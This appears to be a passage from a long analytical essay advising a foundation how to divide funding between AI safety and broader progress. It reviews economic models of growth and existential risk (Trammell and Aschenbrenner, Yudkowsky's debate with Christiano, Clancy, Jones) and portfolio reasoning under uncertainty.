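| 50 | 0.1% | none | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 14.4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 15% | 19.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5% | 14.0% |

Getting the technology 50 years sooner makes people safer only if haste adds less than about 4.4 percentage points to the one-off risk. By the same numbers, a one-year delay adds about 0.1 points of risk, so the delay is worthwhile if the extra year of preparation cuts the one-off risk by more than that. This is a low bar for anyone who thinks AI safety research is making progress.

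### A model in which risk rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI and has predicted human-level AI by the late 2020s. He and Trammell nevertheless argue that people concerned about humanity's survival should usually favour faster technological progress.

They begin with a world that has no safety policy. The yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology A, and people pass through every level in turn. Each level adds its yearly risk multiplied by the time people spend there, so the total is

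X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed) dA,

where speed is how fast A rises. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Suppose people spend 50 years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.1%, then 20 years at a level with a risk of 0.3%, and are safe after that. X is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, which gives a 90% chance of survival. At twice the speed, X is 0.055 and the chance is 95%, even though people reach the more dangerous level sooner.

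In this model, if advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. If it does become safe, faster progress shortens the time people are exposed to the risk. Stopping progress for ever eventually leads to catastrophe, because even a yearly risk of 0.1% compounds to 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000.

Nothing so far explains why the future should become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that, as the philosopher David Thorstad has emphasised, people usually assert this without much defence. Their answer is that wealth buys safety. Let A now also stand for the most that people could consume, and let x be the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for it directly or by banning risky products. Actual consumption and yearly risk are then

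C = A × x and δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. Better technology raises the risk if x stays the same, and restraint lowers it. The model assumes that β is greater than α, so people who hold their consumption steady and put every gain into safety can reduce the risk.

A government chooses x, and it need not care much about the distant future. In the main simulation it discounts later wellbeing by 2% a year. At first people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth more than extra safety, so the government sacrifices nothing and the risk rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, it begins to hold consumption back, until

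β × δ × v = C^(1−γ).

Here v is the value the government places on civilisation's future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The left side is the harm from letting x rise slightly, and the right side is the enjoyment people would get from it. If γ is above 1, v eventually levels off, so the risk falls as consumption rises. With γ = 1.5, the risk halves each time consumption quadruples. With γ = 2, which gives the −1/c function used earlier, it halves each time consumption doubles.

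Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution. The curve's shape depends on γ. If wellbeing follows the logarithm of consumption (γ = 1), the risk falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level. They set γ to 1.5, in line with several economic estimates.

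In their simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% in 2024, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2050 and then declines. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead ten years, the world would skip a decade of risk and its chance of survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points. The *expectation* of faster growth can also help, because a government that expects a more valuable future has more reason to protect it now.

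This result supports the progress camp, but the effect is modest. Ten years of global progress would raise the chance of survival no more than a safety programme that removed all existential risk for ten years. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is still 35% under a government that makes no mistakes by its own standards.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier version, suggested that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is high. The simulation supports this for roughly the first 300 years, during which a world frozen at its 2024 technology, with a constant risk of about 0.1% a year, would be safer than the growing world. After that, the growing world is safer because its risk keeps falling. In this model, growth is therefore the better choice for someone who wants humanity to last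 for millions of years, but not for someone concerned only with the survival of the next ten generations.

### How faster progress can raise the risk

Governments may respond to danger badly or too slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology. After t years, the measures cut risk to 1/(1 + t)² of what it would otherwise be. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the safety measures improve too slowly and catastrophe becomes certain. Acceleration therefore reliably helps only if it also brings safety measures forward.

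They acknowledge that Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley consider actual policy far from optimal, even by conventional standards, but reply that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of wealth. They may be right, but rivalry between governments or companies could be such a failure. A company that fears losing a race may cut its safety work even when its customers would be willing to pay for more.

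When the risk comes from developing technology, the effect of faster development is less clear. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time, so with no change in policy, total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk whether people make it early or late, so speed doesn't affect total risk. If ζ is 1.5, for instance because regulators can't keep up with several inventions at once, doubling the speed raises total risk by 41%.

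Faster progress can become helpful again if policy responds well, because people facing more danger at once will spend more on safety. This works best when one safety measure covers many projects. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects people from every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Stopping progress permanently is still the safest course if all the risk comes from new inventions, because no one then makes the dangerous ones.

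In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), a response from the business blog 2PM, goes much further and calls speed "the only instrument that compresses exposure". That misreads the argument, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the 2024 version that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

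Their model gives moderate support to general growth and very little to a race for more powerful AI. Much of AI's danger seems to be transition risk from introducing systems that nobody yet knows how to control. A faster race would also bring AI sooner without speeding up everything else.

### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argued that AI might be an exception to a belief he grew up with, that economic growth is a large part of human wellbeing. He still held that belief for cases where technology advances steadily. "FAI" is Friendly AI, a powerful system whose goals are good for humanity. He saw the future as a race between people trying to build Friendly AI and people who would build a powerful AI without working out how to give it such goals.

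He expected Friendly AI to need a deep mathematical theory, in which each insight depends on the one before. Such work is *serial*, so adding people speeds it up only a little. He thought unfriendly AI could come from many teams working in *parallel* and combining what worked, and that it would benefit more from raw computing power. On this view, a richer world, with more researchers and computers, helps unfriendly AI more, so he preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035.

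Yudkowsky asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid chances to help economic growth. He didn't recommend causing a recession, which he thought would achieve little and could be dangerous. He had considered publishing a collection of his ideas for increasing growth, such as a national network of self-driving electric cars, but was reluctant to promote anything that would make everyone worse off if it worked.

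Wei Dai, one of the commenters, offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on serial work. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and people currently do 10 units a year on the former and 1 on the latter. In a stagnant economy, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year with the economy, it arrives after about 36. Safety researchers have done 100 units by then in both cases, but with growth there are about 64 fewer years in which something might change the odds.

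Yudkowsky replied that such a change would most likely come from the movement of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. If this adds another 5% a year to the growth of safety work, safety researchers in the stagnant economy would reach 2,000 units after about 92 years, in time to build Friendly AI first. In the growing economy, they would have done only 350 units by the deadline, and their effort would have to grow by about 16% a year in total to succeed. Another commenter considered this the strongest argument that growth might be harmful, but added that growth might also help the movement expand, and nobody knew by how much.

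### What growth speeds up

*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, reverses the argument about serial research. It argues that economic growth without population growth would be more like slowing down time than speeding it up, because each person would get more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a self-driving car, for example, could work during the commute, and so could build further on her own ideas before someone less experienced replaces her.

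Growth does free researchers from chores, but the time saved has to be large to make up for a nearer deadline. Suppose growth lets a researcher work nine hours a day instead of eight, but brings AI forward from 40 years away to 30. The total hours she can work before AI arrives fall by about 16%. The gain would be much larger if growth sped up thinking. AI research assistants may now be doing this, but people building more powerful systems use them too.

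Others in the thread questioned whether growth would speed up AI. One pointed out that research is such a small part of the economy that other influences could easily outweigh the effect of growth. A new cold war, for example, would slow growth but increase spending on military technology. Another argued that chip research already had all the money it could use while safety research didn't, so extra wealth might help safety more. A third thought that people in a richer society would be more willing to fund work with no quick profit, which is more true of safety research than of building AI.

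Christiano thought Yudkowsky's argument needed five claims to be true. He gave none of them more than a 50% chance and put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, as a sceptic could once have done with the Moon landing. He considered one of the five claims irrelevant, merged two others, and gave the remaining claims probabilities that multiply to between 51% and 66%.

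Christiano's case for growth was that it speeds up what people are trying to do more than what they are trying to avoid. If people became 1% more productive, they would learn and build more each year, but they wouldn't age faster, and wars and accidents would become less than 1% more frequent. The world would therefore reach any given technology after fewer wars and with a better-educated population. Yudkowsky asked exactly how this would help. He argued that a decision to delay a dangerous AI would come at the same stage of technology either way, and that faster growth would leave less time to think about it.

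Yudkowsky's argument is weaker in 2026 than in 2013, because much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models. Many teams can run these experiments at the same time, and nobody could have run them before the models existed. This change doesn't weaken Dai's version, which requires only that AI developers are closer to their goal than safety researchers are to theirs. But Dai's version is an argument against speeding up AI, and research on malaria or crop yields does that only slightly. It is therefore a poor reason to reject the foundation's drug programme.

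### Choosing which progress to speed up

Differential progress offers a way between the two sides, since people can build up a society's defences without speeding up everything else. Pandemic preparedness is probably the clearest example. If an outbreak doubles every five days and sewage monitoring detects it 30 days sooner, doctors and officials can start their response with one sixty-fourth as many cases. The monitoring works for both natural and engineered diseases, helps people before any advanced AI exists, and does almost nothing to make AI more powerful. Like controls on weapon ingredients, it also becomes more valuable if AI makes biological weapons easier to build. However, some researchers in the field make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and an accident could start a pandemic.

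The benefit of better forecasting is less clear. Tomasik relays several ideas from Shulman, including forecasting tournaments, prediction markets (in which people bet on future events) and "science courts" to judge technical disputes. These could help governments notice a danger in time. Tomasik worries that they would also speed up technology, and that a single government could use them to get ahead in an arms race. International forecasting projects with public results would avoid some of that danger.

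Tomasik expects social science to do more good than most technology, and recommends work on political structures that would let countries cooperate on AI. Caution has to spread widely to be useful, because if only careful developers slow down, reckless ones are more likely to finish first. Tomasik guesses that direct research on AI's dangers is still better per dollar than encouraging wiser thinking in general, but doubts the difference is vast.

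Tomasik would rather not speed up progress in computer chips, largely for reasons that come from Bostrom. Cheap computing power may bring general AI sooner and favour systems that are hard to understand. It would also let more groups, including extreme ones, join a race to build AI. If chips are far ahead of software, a single breakthrough could have very sudden effects because the computers needed to exploit it would already be in place. Safety research can also help people build dangerous systems. Dai preferred work on giving an AI the right values to work on keeping its goals stable while it improves itself, partly because work on stability is more useful to people building an unfriendly AI.

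People could also try to influence the order in which AI changes the world. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible sequences. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, and today's institutions have to cope. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up economic growth and many kinds of research. People gain experience with AI agents and have more money to spend on safety, but mass unemployment or new weapons could leave governments in turmoil. In the "epistemics first" sequence, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, and they can use the new tools to prepare for what comes next.

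Forethought therefore suggests speeding up tools for better judgement and coordination relative to progress towards superintelligence. It argues that such early changes are easier to predict than later ones, and that only people alive before they happen can shape them. The same tools could mislead people on a huge scale, so Forethought also wants ways to measure which ones deserve trust. It is more confident that the order in which these technologies arrive matters than about which order to expect. The proposal depends on building good AI advisers without building much more powerful AI, which may be difficult if both come from the same models.

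Tomasik warns that broad categories such as "technology" and "social science" are a poor guide to any particular project, and the foundation's institutional reforms illustrate this. Faster building permits would help families who need homes, but also companies that want to build data centres and power plants for AI. Better ways of choosing research could direct more money to vaccines and disease monitoring, or to faster chips. If the foundation wants these reforms to make society safer as well as richer, it could begin with permits for housing and hospitals, and with the agencies that fund public health research.

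## Two attempts to count the benefits against the risk

Two economists have tried to quantify the trade-off between progress and safety. Matt Clancy asked whether faster science does more good than harm if it also brings biological weapons sooner. Charles Jones, co-author of the weak-link model, asked how much to spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. Clancy's question is mainly relevant to the foundation's institutional reforms, and Jones's to its safety grant.

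### A year of science against a year of danger

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Clancy, who works at Coefficient Giving, told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that he had at first thought faster science was obviously good.

In Clancy's model, science raises incomes and lengthens lives. It also leads to a "time of perils", starting around 2038, when small groups will be able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. One more year of science now makes this period start a year earlier. The period lasts until the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide, for instance because of transformative AI. Clancy puts the chance of such a change at 2% a year.

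He explains the arithmetic with a parent who could delay science by a year. The parent's child will live through the time of perils, when everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year. One more year of it costs the child a fraction d of a lifetime's wellbeing. It costs the grandchild the same, because a child who dies young has no children. But the grandchild also gains a fraction x from higher income and y from longer life, so science is worthwhile if

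2d < x + y.

Clancy estimates that a year of science eventually lengthens lives by 0.26% and raises incomes by 0.25%, with the income gain adding 0.125% to lifetime wellbeing. The break-even value of d is half the sum of 0.26% and 0.125%, or about 0.19%.

Clancy estimates both gains from past trends. World life expectancy rose by about four months a year for decades, and he credits science with 56% of the rise. He attributes half of America's 2% annual growth to new technology, and assumes that a year without science would remove a quarter of that half. He bases the quarter partly on how often patents cite research papers and partly on guesses he calls a bit arbitrary.

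His full model also includes delays. Research takes about 20 years to become useful technology, and the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could spread everywhere in weeks, so the danger arrives long before most of the benefits.

Clancy bases his estimate of the danger on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, about half superforecasters and half specialists, debated long-term risks and revised their forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The median biosecurity specialist gave about 10%, though there were only 14 of them. Clancy converts these forecasts into extra deaths per year. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to repeating Covid's 2021 death toll every 48 years, and the specialists' to repeating it every two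 and a half years.

The table gives his results assuming that health gains slow over time, which he considers more realistic. A return of 69 means that a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 69 people who earn $50,000 a year.

| Assumption about the danger | Added deaths per year | Return on science |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | none | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 |
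| Biosecurity specialists | 0.0385% | 48 |
| Break-even | 0.13% | 0 |

If health gains never slow, the returns are several times higher, but the break-even rate rises only to 0.15%. The first version of the paper gave a preferred return of 220 and a break-even range of 0.2 to 0.5%, and Clancy's May 2024 revision lowered both. Either way, pandemics that kill many people without destroying civilisation don't outweigh the benefits of science, even using the specialists' forecasts.

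The Unjournal commissioned three expert evaluations of the paper, including those by Mike Hinge (2024) and Gregory Lewis (2024). The exercise included a replication and a review of the economic and biological assumptions. Clancy published a detailed response.

### When the danger is extinction

In his Forethought essay, Ord asks whether progress brings humanity's end closer. Clancy models this possibility as a yearly chance of extinction during the time of perils. He infers a chance of one in 625,000 from the superforecasters' forecasts and one in 4,375 from the specialists', which is about 140 times as high.

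Whether science does more good than harm now depends on how much the future is worth. Clancy measures this in years of present welfare, where one year is the wellbeing of everyone alive today over a year. On the specialists' figures, his results imply that a year of science is worth about 0.0215 years of present welfare, or eight days, before counting extinction. It also adds a 0.0226% chance of losing the whole future. The gain and the loss are equal if the future is worth about 95 years of present welfare (0.0215/0.000226), and the loss is larger if the future is worth more. On the superforecasters' figures, this threshold is about 19,000 years. If health gains never slow down, the two thresholds are about 470 and 91,000 years.

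A few more centuries at today's population and living standards would pass both of the specialists' thresholds. A 10,000-year future at today's living standards would fall short of the superforecasters' threshold of 19,000. But if people were ten times as rich, each year would be worth a little over twice as much under Clancy's utility function, for a total of about 21,500. Someone who expects that future should be reluctant to speed up science even if the superforecasters are right.

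A discount rate can avoid this conclusion. With a steady population and 1% growth, the future is worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4%, and 19,000 years at 0.05%. Some readers objected that even mild discounting leads to absurd choices. For example, people living 10,000 years ago who discounted at 1.4% would have accepted the loss of everyone born since for a slightly better meal.

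Others replied that discounting reflects how little anyone can know about the distant future. That is a good defence of the 2% rate in Clancy's main model, because the effects of one year's research get harder to trace over time. It is a much weaker reason to discount extinction, because we can know that extinction would end all later human welfare without forecasting what life would be like in the year 3000. Uncertainty about the rate doesn't strengthen the case for discounting extinction either. If 1.4% and 0.05% are equally likely to be right, the expected value of the future is about 9,500 years of present welfare, a hundred times the specialists' lower threshold.

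Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks. Those most worried about AI were also unusually worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier project, specialists' central estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, when there was apparently only one. These are fair reasons to doubt the specialists, but one attack is very little evidence about extinction.

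Even if the specialists are right, Clancy thinks there is a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case slowing down would achieve nothing. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would bring defences sooner. Combined with the 25% chance that the specialists are right, this leaves about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

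Clancy declines to multiply this 6% by what is at stake, because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience. But the stakes are the reason for worrying about extinction at all. A 6% chance of adding 0.0226% to the risk is an expected addition of 0.0014%. The gain from a year of science, averaged over the two sets of forecasts, is about ten days of present welfare. So by his own probabilities, even with a 94% chance of being right, faster science is a bad bet if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare.

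Making science better as well as faster helps only a little. If the time of perils has a 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average, so adding a year raises total extinction risk by about a fiftieth. To offset that, the extra science would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2%, but Clancy estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only 0.26%.

He advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with most of the effort going to science. He compares this to a government that cuts taxes to raise growth and also subsidises clean energy. He makes an exception for unusually dangerous fields, such as experiments that make viruses more harmful. The advice is sensible as long as somebody funds the work to lower risk.

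### How AI changes the benefits of science

Clancy leaves out the dangers of AI itself because companies outside academic science are driving its development. AI enters his model mainly through the 2% yearly chance that past trends stop applying, and transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that chance. In the model, this year's science makes no difference to anyone's income or health after that change. The 2% therefore works like λ in the replacement formula, with AI replacing the benefits of science completely and at once.

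That rate is well below the 5.6% implied by Ord's median arrival date. At 5.6%, the chance that past trends last the 74 years until the benefits arrive falls from 22% to 1.4%, while the chance that they last the 15 years until the danger begins falls only from 74% to 42%. With the simpler treatment of health and everything else unchanged, the break-even rate drops from 0.15% to about 0.01%. The specialists' forecast is nearly four times that, so on their figures science would do more harm than good even without any risk of extinction. The superforecasters' figure is still below the break-even rate.

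This result depends heavily on the 74-year delay. If discoveries reached the average person in 30 years, perhaps because AI sped up development and distribution, the break-even rate would be about 0.08%, twice the specialists' forecast. Anyone who uses Clancy's model with short AI timelines should therefore check whether the delay is realistic before drawing conclusions about science.

AI could also make research more valuable, for example by providing more drugs to test in clinical trials. In the table above, the danger lowers the return by about 20 points on the specialists' figures. The return would fall to zero if AI replaced roughly 70% of the benefits without reducing the danger. If AI doubled the benefits instead, the return would rise from 48 to about 115.

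Neither multiplier is likely to fit all of science. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Clancy's more recent work still relies on past trends. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), he estimates the value of raising American growth from 2% to 2.1% for a single year. Each of 340 million Americans would gain $90 a year for about 25 working years, or $765 billion in all. An extra 1.8 days of life expectancy would add $479 billion, bringing the total to about $1.2 trillion. A calculator that accompanies the essay, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), projects the effects over 300 years.

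The $1.2 trillion figure does not subtract anything for new dangers or for progress that AI would have delivered anyway. If AI has a 10% chance each year of making up the lost growth, the expected income gain falls from $765 billion to about $280 billion, which is still very large for a tenth of a percentage point of growth.

### Jones's price for a safer AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing one death when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Output per person is about $85,000 a year, so an American should be willing to give up as much as 12% of it annually for ten years to remove that risk. Jones points out that the United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output in responding to Covid-19, which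 had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His main calculation counts only people alive today.

Spending won't remove the whole risk, so the right amount also depends on what the money achieves. Jones's formula amounts to

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)].

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending a full year's GDP would remove. A country spends a share s of GDP each year for T years. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is 10.

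Jones finds that the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives results from 5.9% to 29.5%. When he draws the inputs at random from wide ranges, the average is 8.1%. The best amount is at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the draws and zero in a third.

Under Jones's own assumptions, these shares are too high. He values the life a person will have left in ten years at about 120 years of income. The table uses that figure to compare the cost of the spending with its benefit, both in years of income per person.

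| Case | Share of GDP per year | Cost over ten years | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.32 | 0.96 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 2.08 | 0.73 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 2.95 | 1.57 |

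In every row, people pay more than the extra safety is worth to them. This seems to be because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year of sacrifice when it calculates the cost.

Counting the full cost changes the main result. Spending the first 1% of a year's GDP would remove about 0.7% of the half a percentage point of risk that money can affect. That reduction is worth only 0.4% of a year's income, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two median estimates Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the best share is about 8% of GDP. If the risk is 1% but one future generation counts as well, the best share is about 2.5%.

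So the case for spending at least 1% of GDP still holds for people who think the risk is several times higher than Jones's 1%, or who care about future generations. A 1% risk to living people alone doesn't justify spending that much, unless safety work is more effective than he assumes.

The first dollars spent on reducing the risk may well achieve more than Jones assumes. He assumes that removing a quarter of the total risk takes a whole year's GDP, and that the first dollars are only slightly more effective than later ones. Suppose instead that the first $10 billion, about 0.03% of American GDP, lowered a 1% risk to 0.99%. That would be worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion in all. Within Jones's ranges, his answer depends most on the initial risk and the share of it that money can remove, but for any realistic budget, the effectiveness of the first dollars matters more. According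 to a column in DT Next, actual spending is only 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified, so any money added now would still be among the first dollars.

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a second high estimate. Even a planner who puts the risk at only around 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But this assumes the payments continue for ever and bring complete safety, which no research programme can promise.

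### Putting the two in the same units

Clancy's conclusion depends on the far future and Jones's doesn't, mainly because they assume very different levels of risk. Jones's 1% risk over a decade is about 0.1% a year. That is more than four times the yearly extinction risk Clancy infers from the specialists, and about 600 times the risk he infers from the superforecasters.

Jones also assumes that spending on safety makes people safer. Some of it could speed up AI or produce nothing useful, and he doesn't ask whether better institutions would reduce the risk for less money. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like his assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and doesn't consider what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Clancy compares science with giving cash to a middle-income American, but not with targeted work on biological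 or AI risk.

His units let us compare the foundation's options. Suppose the institutional reforms do as much good per dollar as average spending on science, with a return of about 70, and that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A $300 million safety grant would then do equally well if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 1.5 million, even if future generations count for nothing. The required reduction would be one in 3 million if AI replaced half the benefits of science, and one in 760,000 if AI doubled them.

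## How to divide effort when the technology's arrival and effects are uncertain

The foundation has to decide what to do with its $300 million, though nobody knows whether AI will transform most research in three years or in thirty. Funding several things is often right, but not because the future is uncertain, which is the reason people commonly give for funding a bit of everything.

### Why uncertainty alone is no reason to spread

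Suppose a unit of targeted work does 10 units of good if a dominant technology arrives and none if it doesn't. A unit of broad work does 4 units of good if the technology never arrives, but only 1 if it does, because the technology replaces or cancels the rest. With a 70% chance of arrival, the expected values are

targeted: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and broad: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9.

If returns are constant, so that the hundredth unit of work does as much good as the first, a funder who wants to do the most expected good should spend everything on targeted work. An even split would do less good, only 4.45 per unit. This holds even if the funder feels very unsure about the 70%, because that figure already expresses the uncertainty about arrival.

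With constant returns, the best choice also switches abruptly when the chance of arrival crosses 4/13, or about 31%. All the money should go to targeted work above that threshold and to broad work below it.

It can even be reasonable to concentrate on a technology that probably won't arrive. In an old forum note, Max Daniel gave transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving this century, but considered it "worth betting on" because working on it might be the best way to influence the long-term future. That estimate looks much too low in 2026, but the reasoning is sound. In the example above, a 20% chance would justify the bet if targeted work did more than 17 units of good, instead of 10, when the technology arrived.

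### What diminishing returns change

Returns usually fall as spending rises, because people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason, which applies when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem will take between 1 and 1,000 years of research to solve, and is equally likely to take 1 to 10, 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. The 9 years of research after the first year then have a one in three chance of producing the solution. Adding another one in three chance takes 90 more years, and adding the last takes 900 more.

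In such cases the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total spending, so an extra dollar is worth about 1/x, where x is what everyone spends on the problem. If society spends T on targeted work and B on broad work, and the weights from the example still apply, the total value is

7 × ln T + 1.9 × ln B.

The marginal value is 7/T for targeted work and 1.9/B for broad work. Society gets the most value when these are equal, since otherwise it could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other. This happens when targeted work receives 7/(7 + 1.9), or about 79%, of the total. If the foundation were the only funder, it would spend $236 million on targeted work and $64 million on broad work.

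But the best split also depends on what others spend. Suppose they already spend 20 units on broad work and 1 on targeted work, and the foundation has 1 unit to add. Its first dollar is worth 7/1 = 7 in targeted work and 1.9/20 = 0.095 in broad work, a ratio of 74 to 1. Its last dollar is still worth 37 times as much in targeted work, so the foundation should put everything there. It would have reason to fund broad work only once total targeted spending reached about 74 units.

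The table shows how this changes with different assumptions. Unless a row gives different values, the chance of arrival is 70% and others spend 20 units on broad work and 1 on targeted work.

| Assumption | Targeted weight | Broad weight | Targeted share for society | Best use of the foundation's 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7 | 1.9 | 79% | All targeted |
| 31% chance of arrival | 3.1 | 3.07 | 50% | All targeted |
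| 10% chance of arrival | 1 | 3.7 | 21% | All targeted |
| 3% chance of arrival | 0.3 | 3.91 | 7% | 57% targeted |
| 1% chance of arrival | 0.1 | 3.97 | 2% | All broad |
| Broad work does 5 units of good on arrival | 7 | 4.7 | 60% | All targeted |
| Targeted work does 2 units of good on arrival | 1.4 | 1.9 | 42% | All targeted |
| Others spend 20 on targeted work and 1 on broad | 7 | 1.9 | 79% | All broad |

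The foundation's choice depends much more on what others spend than on the chance that the technology arrives. With the original spending, the foundation should put money into broad work only if that chance is below 4%. Swapping the two spending figures reverses the choice, even if beliefs about AI stay the same.

If AI arrives, broad work might do 5 units of good if it is a weak link that AI makes more valuable. Targeted work might do only 2 if it often backfires. For example, a safety project with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm has an expected value of 2. If harm were more likely than good, the expected value would be negative, and the project would not be worth funding even if no one else funded it.

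The logarithm is a poor guide when spending is close to zero, because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. In practice, a clinical trial with a tenth of the money it needs is usually worth nothing. The foundation should therefore use the formula to choose between fields, then check that each grant is large enough to accomplish something.

### Whether a mixed portfolio is a hedge

People often call a mixture of AI work and other work a hedge, which in finance means an investment that pays off when the main one loses money. The other work is a hedge in this sense against AI arriving late or never. It is not a hedge against an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe that a safety grant failed to prevent would also cancel the later benefits of a drug programme.

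Fully hedging, even against late arrival, would give up more than half of the expected good. With constant returns, a funder could guarantee the same result whether or not the technology arrives by spending 23% on targeted work and 77% on broad work. Each unit of money would then do 3.08 units of good, compared with an expected 7 from targeted work alone. Investors accept trades like this because losing their savings would hurt them more than doubling their savings would help. That reason doesn't apply to a charity, because its beneficiaries are different people in each case and saving a person's life is worth as much in a future with AI as in one without it.

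A *risk-averse* funder accepts less expected good in return for more certainty. If it values the logarithm of its own results, it should spend two-thirds of its money on targeted work. That split does 7 units of good if the technology arrives and 1.33 if it doesn't. But this calculation leaves out the good that other people do. If their work does 1,000 units of good whatever happens, and the funder values the logarithm of the total, it should go back to spending everything on targeted work, because its own gains and losses are too small to change how much the next unit matters.

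Risk aversion can also favour taking large risks. Beckstead considers theories on which there is a limit to how good or bad the world can be. Under these theories, people should be extremely cautious when things are going very well but take extreme risks when things are going very badly. Someone who accepted such a theory and expected a terrible future would have reason to fund one long shot instead of dividing money among several projects.

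*Ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of bets whose probabilities are unknown, makes a better case for mixing. For example, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture. Suppose the foundation thinks any chance of arrival between 10% and 90% is defensible, and wants the plan that does best under whichever of these probabilities is worst for it. Targeted work alone yields 1 unit at worst, and broad work alone yields 1.3. A mixture with 23% targeted work yields 3.08 at every probability, so the foundation should choose it even with constant returns.

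However, ambiguity aversion gives a reason to mix only because the range includes 31%, the chance at which the better option changes. If the foundation considered only chances between 40% and 90% defensible, targeted work would be better throughout, and ambiguity aversion would give no reason to mix. Some people who recommend a hedge against short or long timelines may have ambiguity aversion in mind, but they should check whether any defensible forecast would change their choice.

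### Learning, moral doubt and different skills

A funder can also spread money to learn what works. Suppose targeted work does either 14 units of good per unit of money or none, with equal probability, and a $10 million pilot would show which. The average is still 7, so without the pilot, the foundation should spend all $300 million on targeted work. With the pilot, it can spend the other $290 million on broad work if targeted work turns out to do no good, which raises the expected good by about 13%. The value of keeping such choices open is called *option value*. It justifies a small early grant in an unfamiliar field, and it can justify keeping a team together so it can grow later, but not a permanent even split.

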